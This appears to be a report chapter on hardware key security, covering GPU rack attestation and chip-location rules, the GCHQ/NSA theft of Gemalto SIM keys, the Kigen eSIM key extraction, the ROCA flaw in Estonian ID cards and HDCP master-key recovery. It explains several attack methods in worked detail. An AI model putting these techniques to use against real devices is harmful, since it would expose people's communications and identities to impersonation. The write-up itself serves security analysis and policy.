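NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 is a whole rack containing 72 GPUs, ordinary processors and the switches that connect them. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, explain in the summary of a conference talk that it is difficult to attest all these parts as one system. Each part can prove its own identity, but the verifier also needs to know that the parts are in the same rack. Otherwise the owner could move a GPU elsewhere and forward the verifier's challenges to it, or substitute a different GPU's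 answers. Researchers have already passed off a borrowed GPU's report in this way. Nertney and Gilson list preventing such relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still has to solve, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards.

They also mention out-of-band attestation, which generally means querying the hardware through a separate management connection instead of through the software that uses it. This might let an inspector check a GPU without entering the customer's part of the system. Out-of-band attestation would not prevent relaying, because the owner usually runs the management network too.

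### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has also begun to use attestation to monitor where its GPUs are. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

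According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions that NVIDIA has sold. The tool estimates location from data the servers send and from how long messages take to arrive.

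The identity key should make it harder for an owner to report one GPU as another, provided the tool ties each location estimate to an attested GPU. As described earlier, the timing measurement can only locate whichever device answers. Coverage is probably a bigger limitation, because a buyer of smuggled GPUs has no reason to install the software. NVIDIA might notice that a GPU has stopped reporting but would not learn where it went.

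### US bills on chip location

Congress may soon require something similar. Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it harder to smuggle advanced chips to China. An amendment from that August, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required each covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before it could be exported.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). According to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of the bill becoming law, a "chip security mechanism"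 that can reliably show whether someone has diverted an exported chip, as far as practicable. But periodic audits of the buyer's site count as such a mechanism, so the department could comply without making any chip report its location. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, and that an owner with notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. This seems right, although the department could make its audits random.

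The chip industry has questioned whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA seems to have been more optimistic in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled NVIDIA representatives telling him that of course they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers makes Foster's account more believable.

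By July 2026, supporters expected to attach the bill and two other measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three export-control bills. Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the full text could appear within days. Congress had not yet passed the package, and its final wording will determine whether the Commerce Department can still rely on audits alone.

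## SIM and eSIM keys: Gemalto in 2010–11 and Kigen in 2025

The maker of a TPM or a GPU can hand out its chips' public keys without revealing a secret. A SIM card instead shares a secret number, called Ki (K in 3G and later networks), with the phone network, so the card maker has to send the network a list of these secrets. In 2010 British and American intelligence agencies were collecting these lists in bulk. Newer eSIMs have key pairs and certificates, and in 2025 researchers extracted the private key from one of them.

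### One secret in two places

When a phone connects, the exchange runs roughly as follows.

1. The phone tells the network which SIM card it contains.
2. The network looks up that card's Ki and picks a random number. From the two it calculates the correct response and a session key for encrypting the traffic.
3. The network sends the random number to the card.
4. The card does the same calculation with its own copy of Ki, returns the response and gives the session key to the phone.
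5. If the response is correct, the phone and the network start encrypting.

Networks from 3G onwards also prove their identity to the card, but the session key still depends on the long-term secret (Ki) and a random number that anyone nearby can record. Someone who obtains Ki can repeat the calculation and decrypt a call, even one recorded years earlier. They may also be able to clone the card.

According to *Study on Long Term Key Update Procedures (LTKUP)* (2019), from the mobile phone standards body 3GPP, the card maker typically generates the keys and sends them to the operator in batches, because it makes the cards in batches. 3GPP has no standard for this transfer, so its security depends on what the two companies arrange. The transfer is an attractive target because a single file can contain hundreds of thousands of keys, and copying it leaves the original in place and every card working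 normally.

### What GCHQ and the NSA collected

The Intercept (2015) revealed in February 2015 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had jointly targeted SIM card makers and phone networks. The report used documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The most prominent target was Gemalto, a company registered in the Netherlands that made about 2 billion SIM cards a year for some 450 networks. Gemalto later had a dispute with Estonia over the keys in the country's identity cards.

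The documents show that GCHQ looked for lists of keys in communications it had already intercepted and, separately, broke into companies' computers. News reports tended to merge the two activities. For example, PBS's *NSA helped British steal cell phone codes, latest Snowden leak reveals* describes spies entering Gemalto's networks and stealing the keys there. The detailed counts The Intercept published come from the searches of intercepted communications.

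GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010) explains why the searches worked. Card makers and networks often exchanged lists of keys by email or file transfer, with encryption that GCHQ could break or occasionally with none. Analysts had been looking for these lists by hand, and the agency wanted to automate the search. In a trial from December 2009 to March 2010, its program found more than 106,000 keys that it could match to particular SIM cards, by The Register's count (2015). About four fifths of them, 84,874, belonged to one Somali network. GCHQ had no interest in Somali networks, but it passed the keys to the NSA. Others came from Afghanistan, Iran, Yemen, India, Serbia, Iceland and Tajikistan. Some keys may still have been encrypted when found, so not all were necessarily usable.

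Larger figures are harder to interpret. GCHQ's *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial*, a slide about the same trial, lists 300,000 keys from a Somali provider, more than three times the number in the written report. The Intercept dates the larger total to June 2010, which may explain the difference. It also reports that the agencies harvested millions of keys in three months. GCHQ may well have acquired millions of keys, but it did not intercept all of them on their way to a network, because its overall totals included keys from partners and keys it had calculated itself. The agency noted that a few keys could often serve as "seeds" for much larger batches, presumably because some suppliers generated keys predictably.

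There is less evidence for the break-ins. On a slide titled *CNE access to core mobile networks*, GCHQ reported planting malicious software on several Gemalto machines and added, "believe we have their entire network". It also listed phone networks' authentication servers, which store every subscriber's keys, as a source. To find a way into Gemalto, the agencies read employees' emails and obtained logins for their Facebook accounts. One employee in Thailand drew their attention by sending encrypted files. In 2011 GCHQ targeted the email accounts of staff in France and Poland, hoping to get into the centres where Gemalto wrote keys onto cards. It was also preparing an operation against Giesecke & Devrient, a German competitor.

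### Gemalto's reply

Gemalto (2015) published its findings six days after the story appeared, concluding that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". Its records showed that in June 2010 an outsider had tried to spy on the office network at a French site. In July somebody had sent a customer fake emails from Gemalto addresses, with an attachment that could download malicious code. Gemalto had also detected attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers. It did not know at the time who was responsible.

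It therefore seems well established, from both GCHQ's slide and Gemalto's records, that there was a break-in, but GCHQ and Gemalto gave conflicting accounts of how far the intruders got. Gemalto said they reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys and had no connection to the networks that produced cards. GCHQ may have exaggerated when it claimed to have the entire network, and if it was still trying to reach the card centres in 2011, it probably did not have full access to them before then. But Gemalto based its assurance on a very short investigation of its own systems. Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, told The Intercept that a true forensic investigation was impossible in the time (*Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know*, 2015). No published document shows GCHQ taking keys from Gemalto's production systems, though the published documents are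 only a small selection.

Gemalto also said that it had widely adopted secure transfer by 2010, so only rare exceptions could have exposed keys. GCHQ's report partly supports this, because the agency had noticed large SIM suppliers increasingly using strong encryption. GCHQ counted 1,719 associations between email addresses and messages containing keys, and only 38 involved SIM suppliers. Gemalto presented this as 2 per cent of key exchanges, but GCHQ was counting addresses rather than exchanges or keys. In addition, 298 of the associations were with general email services that employees of any of these companies might have used.

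Gemalto's other example was Pakistan, where it had used its secure system and GCHQ's searches had failed. GCHQ thought the reason might be better security or poor targeting. However, GCHQ already had a store of keys for the two Pakistani networks involved. Encrypting keys in transit doesn't protect them if somebody can get them from a partner, a network's server or a predictable generator.

Gemalto said it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve networks in the documents, including the Somali one. If so, the largest set of keys taken in the trial did not involve Gemalto. This claim also rests on the company's word, although the networks could easily have contradicted it.

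Gemalto's claim that only 2G calls were at risk is the most doubtful. The company argued that someone with a 3G or 4G key could not connect to the network and so could not spy. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that no encryption is secure once its keys are stolen, and suggested that Gemalto might be relying on additional keys that it assumed were safe.

That assumption had some basis. In 3G and 4G, the calculation commonly also uses a value called OP, which the network chooses and uses for large batches of cards or for all of them. According to 3GPP, networks typically send OP to the card maker by non-electronic means. If they already did so in 2010, a spy who had intercepted only an emailed list of keys would have lacked OP. GCHQ's report also lists 3G keys as future work for its search program. But a network's authentication server needs both K and OP,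 and GCHQ's slide lists those servers as a source of "K's" as well as "Ki's". Gemalto's claim may have been correct for many of the intercepted lists, but it was wrong as a general statement about stolen keys.

Even for 2G, Gemalto pointed out that most cards in the affected countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. This limited how long a stolen key was useful against new calls, but a spy who had recorded the traffic could still decrypt it after the owner threw the card away.

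### Attempts to make the transfer safer

According to 3GPP, which calls the loss of these keys "catastrophic", the only standard way to recover from a leaked Ki is to replace the card, or the whole downloaded subscription on an eSIM, and update the network's copy of the key. Deutsche Telekom responded to the Gemalto story by changing the encryption algorithms on its cards. Nine years after the story, the industry was still working on a way to replace keys remotely, and the European standards body ETSI published *Study on detailed Long Term Key Update Process (LTKUP) detailed solutions* (2024).

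The guidance on transferring keys has improved, but it is not binding. *Security Guidelines for Exchange of UICC Credentials* (2020), from GSMA, the trade association of mobile networks, recommends that companies encrypt each key separately, then encrypt the file that contains them, then send the file over an encrypted connection. It advises against sending keys by email or unencrypted, as GCHQ had found companies doing.

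The two companies still need a first shared secret to protect the others. The GSMA suggests that two or more employees each generate one share of it and send the shares separately, for example on paper in tamper-evident bags. An HSM at each end then combines them. If the shares are 0110 and 1011, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match gives the secret, 1101. Someone who opens only one bag learns nothing about the secret, because every value is still possible.

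The card maker and the network can also avoid sending a list by calculating each card's key from a shared master key, as banks do for payment cards. This carries the same risk if somebody steals the master key.

Protocols can also be designed on the assumption that keys will sometimes leak. *Forward Secrecy Extension to the Improved Extensible Authentication Protocol Method*, an internet standard by Arkko, Norrman and Preuß Mattsson, adds a temporary secret to each connection. It cites the SIM thefts as a motive. A toy version with the public numbers 23 and 5 shows how this works.

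- The phone picks 4 as its secret, calculates 5<sup>4</sup> and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 4.
- The network picks 3, calculates 5<sup>3</sup> and sends the remainder, which is 10.
- The phone calculates 10<sup>4</sup> and the network calculates 4<sup>3</sup>. Both get a remainder of 18.

An eavesdropper sees the 4 and the 10 but cannot work out the shared result when the numbers are realistically large. The standard uses elliptic curves for this exchange and mixes the result into the session key, so a stolen K is no longer enough to decrypt recorded traffic. The thief has to interfere with the connection while it is being set up, which takes more effort and is easier to detect. Existing SIM cards can stay in use, but the extension is optional, and both the phone and the network have to support it.

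### How an eSIM gets its secrets

An eSIM is a secure element that can download a phone subscription over the internet. The subscription arrives as a profile, a software package that includes Ki and other secrets belonging to the network. The network still keeps its own copy of Ki.

The download server must verify that it is sending the profile to a tamper-resistant chip and not to somebody's laptop, so each eSIM has an identity key and a certificate. The server checks the certificate and encrypts the profile so that only that chip can read it. According to GSMA's *eSIM Compliance Report* (2025), products must pass a compliance process to get the certificates that let them work with one another. One company's eSIM can therefore work with hundreds of networks, but each network has to trust chips from companies it has never dealt with.

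On 9 July 2025 Security Explorations, a research lab, announced in *eSIM security research (GSMA eUICC compromise and certificate theft)* (2025) that it had broken an eSIM made by Kigen, which says its software runs on more than 2 billion SIMs. The lab, which gives a fuller account in *eSIM security*, had extracted the chip's private identity key and sent Kigen cryptographic proof in March. Kigen confirmed the proof three days later. Nobody disputes that the key leaked, unlike in the Gemalto case.

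The flaw was in the software, not the chip, which was a certified Infineon product designed to resist physical attack. eSIMs run small programs on a system called Java Card, which is supposed to stop the programs from reading each other's data. The researchers installed a program that got around this restriction and read the chip's memory. They had published similar flaws in 2019, but Oracle, which owns Java Card, had treated them as minor. Kigen said it had written its own version of Java Card from scratch and had not known about those findings.

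### What one eSIM's identity could obtain

Once they had the key and certificate, the researchers no longer needed the chip. They used a program on an ordinary computer to imitate the eSIM, and download servers sent it profiles it could decrypt. They obtained profiles from AT&T, Vodafone, O2, Orange, Bouygues Telecom, DTAC, China Mobile, its Hong Kong subsidiary and T-Mobile. These contained the networks' own programs, subscriber keys, and the keys that networks use to manage SIMs remotely. Only T-Mobile in the United States asked for the chip's identifier before activation. None of the servers seemed to detect that a single chip was collecting subscriptions from networks in several countries.

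The researchers had bought all these subscriptions themselves. The stolen identity did not let them download a profile that another customer had already installed, because the server ties each profile to the first chip that requests it. They did not test whether someone could obtain profiles still waiting for other customers, because success would have taken a subscription away from a real person.

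The researchers tested cloning in July 2025 with their own subscription from Orange in Poland. They put the same profile on eSIMs in two phones. When they switched on the second phone, it began receiving the calls and text messages instead of the first. After they switched it off, the first phone could reconnect, but it never got the messages it had missed. Many banks and email services send login codes by text message, so a thief with a copy of someone's profile could use it to get into that person's other accounts. The thief would first need to obtain the profile, for example by breaking into the eSIM in the victim's phone. The researchers have not shown that they can do that to a mainstream phone.

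### The response from Kigen and the GSMA

Kigen paid the researchers $30,000 and agreed with them on a 90-day nondisclosure period. Kigen's *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025) attributes the problem to a test profile used across the industry to check phones' radios. Earlier versions of the profile contained publicly known keys that let someone with physical access to the eSIM install a malicious program. Kigen sent its customers an update that blocks such installations and strengthens Java Card. The GSMA released a safer test profile in June 2025 and, according to The Hacker News' *eSIM Vulnerability* (2025), deprecated all earlier versions.

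Security Explorations objects that the test profile only gave attackers a way onto the chip. The flaw that exposed the identity key was in Kigen's Java Card software, and an attacker with a network's remote-management keys might be able to exploit it without physical access to the chip. The researchers simulated this route but did not use it on a live network. Their account of the cause is more convincing than Kigen's, because no program should be able to read the identity key, however it got onto the chip. When they installed their test program on a Giesecke+Devrient eSIM through the same test profile, the Kigen attack did not carry over directly, because that chip protected its memory better.

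It is unclear whether anyone has revoked certificates. Blocking the one stolen identity would be simple, but the same flaw could expose the key of any vulnerable chip. To be safe, Kigen would have to replace millions of certificates and install each new one on its chip. The old certificates will not expire soon either. The researchers found that a Kigen eSIM's certificate was valid for 100 years and the Giesecke+Devrient one for 7,984 years, presumably because its maker also chose an expiry date in the year 9999.

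The dispute continued after the announcement. In late July the researchers reported that they could alter the eSIM's firmware, because the update mechanism relied on secret keys stored in the firmware. Weeks later, they had received no reply. Gowdiak, who runs the lab, wrote to a security mailing list that August that Kigen's guidance on identifying vulnerable cards was also wrong, since a card with a different version number had the same Java Card flaws. Kigen would not let the lab test the update on the lab's own cards, and offered only to collect the cards and install the update at a Kigen site. The lab also sent reports to Samsung and to Thales, which now owns Gemalto.

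In March 2026 Kigen announced that its eSIMs had passed the GSMA's security assurance scheme (*Kigen GSMA eSA certified eSIMs bring security patching at scale*, IoT Now, 2026). This is some evidence of improvement, but the chip that the researchers broke had security certification too.

### Bulk theft and a single stolen identity

A stolen Ki exposes one subscriber's calls, so an agency that wants to listen to a whole country needs lists of Kis. The Kigen key did not directly expose anyone's calls, but every network that the researchers tried would send secrets to whoever held it, because the networks trusted the same certificates. By the lab's count, 74 accredited sites could create eSIM identities in July 2025, and a network that accepts all certified eSIMs relies on every one of those sites and every chip.

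The use of a stolen key is also easier to detect in the Kigen case than in the Gemalto case. An agency that decrypts recorded calls with Ki sends nothing to the network, so the network's operator cannot detect it. A stolen eSIM identity is useful only if the thief presents it to a server, and the server's operator can look for one chip making too many requests or refuse unexpected chips. In 2025 the servers apparently did neither, but adding these checks is much easier than dealing with a file of secret keys that was copied five years earlier.

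Security Explorations spent about eight months on its initial research into the Kigen eSIM. It then withheld the technical details because parties associated with states had shown interest in them. If an intelligence agency had extracted the key first, it would have had good reason to keep quiet, as GCHQ did with Gemalto, and Kigen might still not know about the theft.

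## Weak and copied keys in Estonia's identity cards, 2017–18

Estonians use the chip in their identity card to log in to government services, sign documents and vote online. In 2017 researchers found that hundreds of thousands of these cards had generated keys that an attacker could work out from public information. In 2018 the authorities also announced that the card maker, Gemalto, had created some keys outside the chip, where someone could have copied them. GCHQ and the NSA had previously sought Gemalto's SIM card keys. No one is known to have stolen Estonian keys in either case.

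### Infineon's shortcut

The weak keys came from a software library that Infineon supplied with its chips. The library apparently sped up the search for RSA primes by avoiding numbers with small factors. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, described its method. They could not read the code, which was locked inside the chip, so they worked backwards from a large number of keys. Every prime had the form

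p = k·M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

where "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. For a 2048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes, from 2 to 701, and the chip chooses only k and a. None of those 126 primes divides any power of 65537, so none of them divides p either. About one in 60 of the resulting candidates is prime, compared with one in 355 odd numbers of that size.

However, dividing the powers of 65537 by M gives only some of the remainders that a prime can have. If M were 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, a larger prime could have a remainder of 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29, but a power of 65537 could have only 1, 17, 19 or 23. The library could not generate half of all primes. If M were 210, it could not generate three quarters of them, because the powers give only 12 of the 48 possible remainders.

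With the real M, the formula misses nearly all primes. Each prime in a 2048-bit key has 1024 bits, but M has 971, which leaves about 53 bits for k. There are about 2<sup>256</sup> values of 65537<sup>a</sup> mod M. The chip therefore chooses from about 2<sup>309</sup> numbers, whereas 1024 random bits would allow 2<sup>1024</sup>. The pattern allows an attack much faster than trying all 2<sup>309</sup> numbers one by one, which nobody could do.

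### How a public key gives itself away

If two primes both leave a remainder on the list, so does their product. For example, 47 and 53 leave remainders of 17 and 23 when divided by 30, and their product, 2,491, leaves 1. The product is part of the public key, so anyone can check its remainder without knowing the primes.

With M = 30, half of all ordinary keys would pass this check by chance. The researchers' test sets M to the product of the first 39 primes, which reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 2<sup>154</sup>, and it takes microseconds. In trials it recognised every one of 3 million keys from Infineon's library and raised no false alarms on a million keys from OpenSSL, a widely used software library. The researchers published the test so that people could check their own keys, though an attacker could also use it to pick targets.

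### The cost of breaking a key

The attack uses the mathematician Don Coppersmith's method for calculating a whole prime from half of its bits. The method works equally well with a remainder in place of the bits. An attacker could guess a, calculate the 971-bit remainder and use Coppersmith's method to look for k, but there are far too many values of a to try.

The researchers needed only 512 bits, half of a 1024-bit prime, and M gave them 971, so they could drop some of its small primes. Dropping primes also shortens the list of possible remainders, just as dropping the factor 7 from 210 shortens it from 12 to 4. By choosing which primes to drop, they kept about 553 bits and reduced the work to at most 21 billion guesses, each taking about a fifth of a second.

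Nemec and colleagues estimated the worst-case costs below. On average, an attacker would need half as much.

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost of renting computers from Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | 6 cents |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> years | Out of reach |
| 4096 bits | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

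The work is easy to divide among processors, so a thousand cores could break any affected 2048-bit key in less than two months. Affected 3072-bit keys are harder to break than 4096-bit ones, because the library used the same M for 3072-bit keys as for 2048-bit keys, which left the researchers fewer primes to drop.

The researchers broke randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits. For 2048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys themselves and broke the 24 they knew would be quickest to break. The figure for a typical 2048-bit key is therefore an extrapolation, but a reliable one, because the time depends almost entirely on the number of guesses. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair, reports that the cryptographer Dan Bernstein later made the attack 5 to 25 per cent more efficient.

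### Certified products

The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw, which became known as ROCA. They found affected keys in Slovak identity cards, on the software-sharing site GitHub and in security tokens. They also tested 41 laptop models with TPMs, and 10 produced affected keys. An attacker who factored a TPM's endorsement key could use it as if they had stolen it. The key is permanent, so the researchers expected that organisations would have to replace whole laptops.

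Many of these products had passed security certification, including under the Common Criteria, an international standard. An accredited laboratory tests the product against set requirements and a national body reviews the laboratory's work, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of how such evaluations fail. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificate. But the ROCA paper notes that Infineon provided its library only as compiled code, even for certification, which would have made the shortcut harder to spot.

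In *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, Švenda (2025), one of the researchers who found ROCA, suggests some more general reasons why laboratories miss flaws: they have limited time and want to keep the manufacturer as a customer, while buyers rely on the certificate without knowing what anyone tested. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that commercial pressure was the reason in Infineon's case.

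Certificates weren't much help after the flaw was discovered either. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certification records, traced the Estonian chip's certificate to the flawed library, but only by following references between certificates and knowing which library version to look for. The entry for ROCA in the main US vulnerability database was incomplete or even misleading, so many users struggled to find out whether their products had the flaw.

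### Estonia replaces its keys

The researchers told Infineon in early February 2017 and Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) on 30 August, almost seven months later. According to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017), a former president complained that the makers had not told Estonia. Gemalto later said it had given a warning in June, which Estonia denied (ERR News' *PPA say no to ID card compromise*).

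The first official notice put the number of affected cards at almost 750,000, all issued since October 2014, and described the risk as theoretical. Schneier (2017), in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, guessed that the problem was worse than the politicians were saying. The authorities restricted access to the database of public keys, since an attacker needs a card's public key to begin an attack.

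Cybernetica estimated that replacing every card would take at least a year. But the chip could also generate elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect. RIA and its partners wrote an update that made each card generate new keys of this type, still inside the chip, and obtain new certificates. Cardholders could install it at home or at a police service point. Estonia already had a system for updating cards remotely, because it had once needed to correct badly coded certificates, but it was not ready for so many cards at once.

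RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) gives the timetable:

- **25 October 2017:** RIA released the update.
- **31 October:** The main updating effort began and immediately ran into technical problems.
- **3 November:** The police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. Holders could not use them online until they updated.
- **8 December:** About 327,000 cards had new certificates.
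- **31 March 2018:** Last day to update. The police planned to revoke the remaining certificates permanently the next day.

The authorities had some control over these dates because nobody was known to have broken a card. According to Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian-language newspaper, police officials said that a single confirmed break would oblige them to close all the affected cards. Existing signatures remained valid because Estonia's system time-stamps each one, which can prove that somebody signed before the flaw became known. Some people switched to a phone-based identity, which did not have the flaw and gained 26,000 users.

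### Keys from outside the chip

Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, had meanwhile found two identity cards with the same public key. Two chips that generate their own keys will practically never produce the same one, so a machine outside the chips must have made the key and written it to both, which Estonia's contract prohibited. Parsovs told RIA in February 2017, the same month Infineon learned about ROCA, but confirming the finding took more than a year.

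RIA asked Cybernetica to check. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, Cybernetica and researchers at the university concluded that 74,581 cards had keys generated outside the chip. By the time the authorities announced this in May 2018, only about 12,500 of the cards were still in use. Their holders had two weeks to replace them before the certificates were revoked.

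Most of these cards did not share a key with another card, so the investigators needed other evidence. Different RSA generators choose primes from slightly different ranges, which affects the first eight bits of the public key. *Analysis and use of RSA keypair generation bias* (2020), from Švenda's research group, CRoCS, explains that for keys made on the Estonian chip, these bits should have a value from 144 to 167. Some keys on the cards had values outside that range, so they must have been made elsewhere.

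*Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) reports that several private keys were each on the cards of more than one person, so those people could impersonate each other. Parsovs also found certificates in which a manufacturing error had corrupted the public key. A corrupted RSA key may no longer be the product of two large primes, which can make it much easier to factor. In one case, Parsovs recovered the complete private key.

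Unlike the ROCA keys, the keys generated outside the chip were not easy to calculate. The risk was that somebody might have kept copies. The police said they had no sign of this, but Arne Ansper of Cybernetica doubted that even a very thorough investigation could establish whether anyone had stolen a key.

Ansper thought Gemalto had probably wanted to save time. Generating a key on the chip could take minutes, and Gemalto had set up the machines at police service points where people waited to have their cards updated. The police said they had not known that those machines were generating keys outside the chip.

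### The lawsuits

On 26 September 2018 the police sued Gemalto for a contractual penalty of €152 million, or about €2,000 for each card. According to ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*, the police said Cybernetica's analysis clearly showed deliberate action by the company. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reports a separate claim. Gemalto denied breaching the contract. It said it had been negotiating a settlement in good faith until the police broke off the talks, and announced legal action of its own.

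The claims did not end Estonia's relationship with Gemalto. Estonia changed suppliers at the end of 2018, but it had signed the contract with the new supplier, now called Idemia, in April 2017, before either problem became public. Thales, which now owns Gemalto, makes Estonia's current cards under an eight-year agreement, according to Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia*, published in June 2026. Officials say they can upgrade the new cards' security without replacing the cards.

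### Testing keys from outside

A buyer who tries out a card with a weak key will not notice anything wrong, because the card produces valid signatures and its key looks like any other random number. Švenda's group first noticed Infineon's pattern by comparing the statistics of more than 60 million key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card. A copied key is even harder to detect, because copying does not change it.

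One of several tests that outsiders can run on a large collection of public keys finds RSA keys that share a prime. Estonia did not need this test. The small public keys 33 and 55, for example, have a greatest common divisor of 11, which is very easy to compute and gives the factors of both. The ROCA paper describes how an earlier team used this method on 3.2 million keys from Taiwanese identity cards and recovered 184 private keys.

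| Test | What it can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA test | Keys with Infineon's pattern | Keys made in a similar way with a number other than 65537 |
| Search for identical public keys | One key certified for two cards | A copy on a server, or a clone that uses the original card's certificate |
| Check of the first eight bits | Keys that the expected chip could not have made | Outside keys that happen to fall in the chip's range |
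| Search for shared primes | RSA keys with a prime in common | Weak keys that do not share a prime |

Only the search for identical keys also works on elliptic-curve keys, such as those Estonia adopted. A pattern in their secret numbers does not produce a visible pattern in the public keys, so an outsider would have to know roughly what weakness to look for. A manufacturer that deliberately weakened its generator could also design it to pass all the known tests.

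The tests also depend on access to public keys. Parsovs used Estonia's online directory of certificates to find the identical keys. Nemec and colleagues used it to sample 130,152 citizens and found affected keys in more than half of the cards. For each of three other countries, Nemec and colleagues had only a few documents and could not tell how widespread the problem was. Estonia restricted the directory in 2017 because it would also have helped an attacker. A register of AI chips would involve the same choice, since inspectors would need the list of public keys to test them, but a state that had the list could look for weak keys to attack.

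Another approach is to rely less on any one generator by combining the output of two independent ones, as Nemec and colleagues suggest. They cite a scheme by Parsovs in which the manufacturer and the cardholder each contribute half of a longer RSA key. A forger would need both halves, so the cardholder's half would still protect the key if the manufacturer's was weak or copied. However, existing software and procedures would have to change.

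Independent testing has not become much easier since. In May 2025 Švenda said the certification system had changed little. When the group asked about testing the chip in Estonia's later cards, it could not get the design or the source code. It could get samples only by signing a nondisclosure agreement, which would have prevented it from publishing the results.

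## Keys shared by every device: HDCP in 2010 and Keystone in 2026

Infineon's shortcut weakened hundreds of thousands of Estonian keys, but an attacker still had to break each one separately. In some product lines, every device depends on the same secret, so anyone who learns it can imitate any of them. Such a secret leaked in 2010 from HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), which encrypts video sent from a disc player to a television. In October 2026 a thief took one from Keystone, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency.

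### One matrix behind every player and television

Intel developed HDCP to stop people from copying films from the cable between a player and a screen. The player encrypts the picture and sends it only to a screen that can prove it has keys from a licensed manufacturer. The two devices often come from companies that have never dealt with each other, so they need a way to agree on a secret without outside help.

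A central authority holds the master key, a square table of secret numbers called a matrix. The matrix is symmetric, meaning that each row is the same as the column in the same position. A small one might have the rows (2, 5, 1), (5, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 6). The authority gives each device a public list of ones and zeros, and a private list of numbers calculated from the matrix.

Suppose device A has the public list (1, 1, 0). The ones are in the first and second places, so the authority adds the first and second rows to get A's private list, (7, 8, 5). Device B has the public list (0, 1, 1), so its private list is the sum of the second and third rows, (6, 7, 10).

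To connect, the devices swap public lists. B's public list has ones in the second and third places, so A adds the second and third numbers in its private list, 8 + 5, to get 13. A's public list has ones in the first and second places, so B adds the first and second numbers in its private list, 6 + 7, and also gets 13. The results match because both devices have added the same four numbers from the matrix (5, 1, 3 and 4). The player then sends a nonce to the television. The television returns a short value calculated from the nonce and the shared number, and the player checks it.

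Real HDCP uses 40 places instead of three. Each public list has 20 ones and 20 zeros, and each number in a private list has 56 bits. The published specification did not explain how the authority calculated the private lists, but this made no difference. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001) proved in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that any method that lets every pair of devices agree in this way is equivalent to using a 40-by-40 matrix.

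### From the matrix to new devices, and back

Someone who has the matrix can do whatever the authority can. In the small version, they could invent device C with the public list (1, 0, 1) and add the first and third rows to get its private list, (3, 9, 7). When C connects to A, C calculates 3 + 9 and A calculates 7 + 5, so both get 12. A cannot tell that the authority never issued C's keys. Real HDCP has about 138 billion possible public lists, so a forger would not run out of them. The forger could also listen to any two devices swapping their public lists, calculate their shared number and decrypt the video.

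Someone who has extracted the private lists from A, B and C can also work backwards to the matrix. Adding A's list to C's and subtracting B's gives (4, 10, 2), and half of that is (2, 5, 1), the first row of the matrix. Similar calculations give the other two rows.

For HDCP, an attacker needs the private lists of 40 devices whose public lists are independent, meaning that none can be calculated from the others. Crosby and colleagues found that 40 random devices meet this condition about 30 per cent of the time, and that 50 devices almost always include 40 that do. Devices give out their public lists freely, so the attacker can check for independence before taking any device apart. The final calculation takes seconds on a desktop computer.

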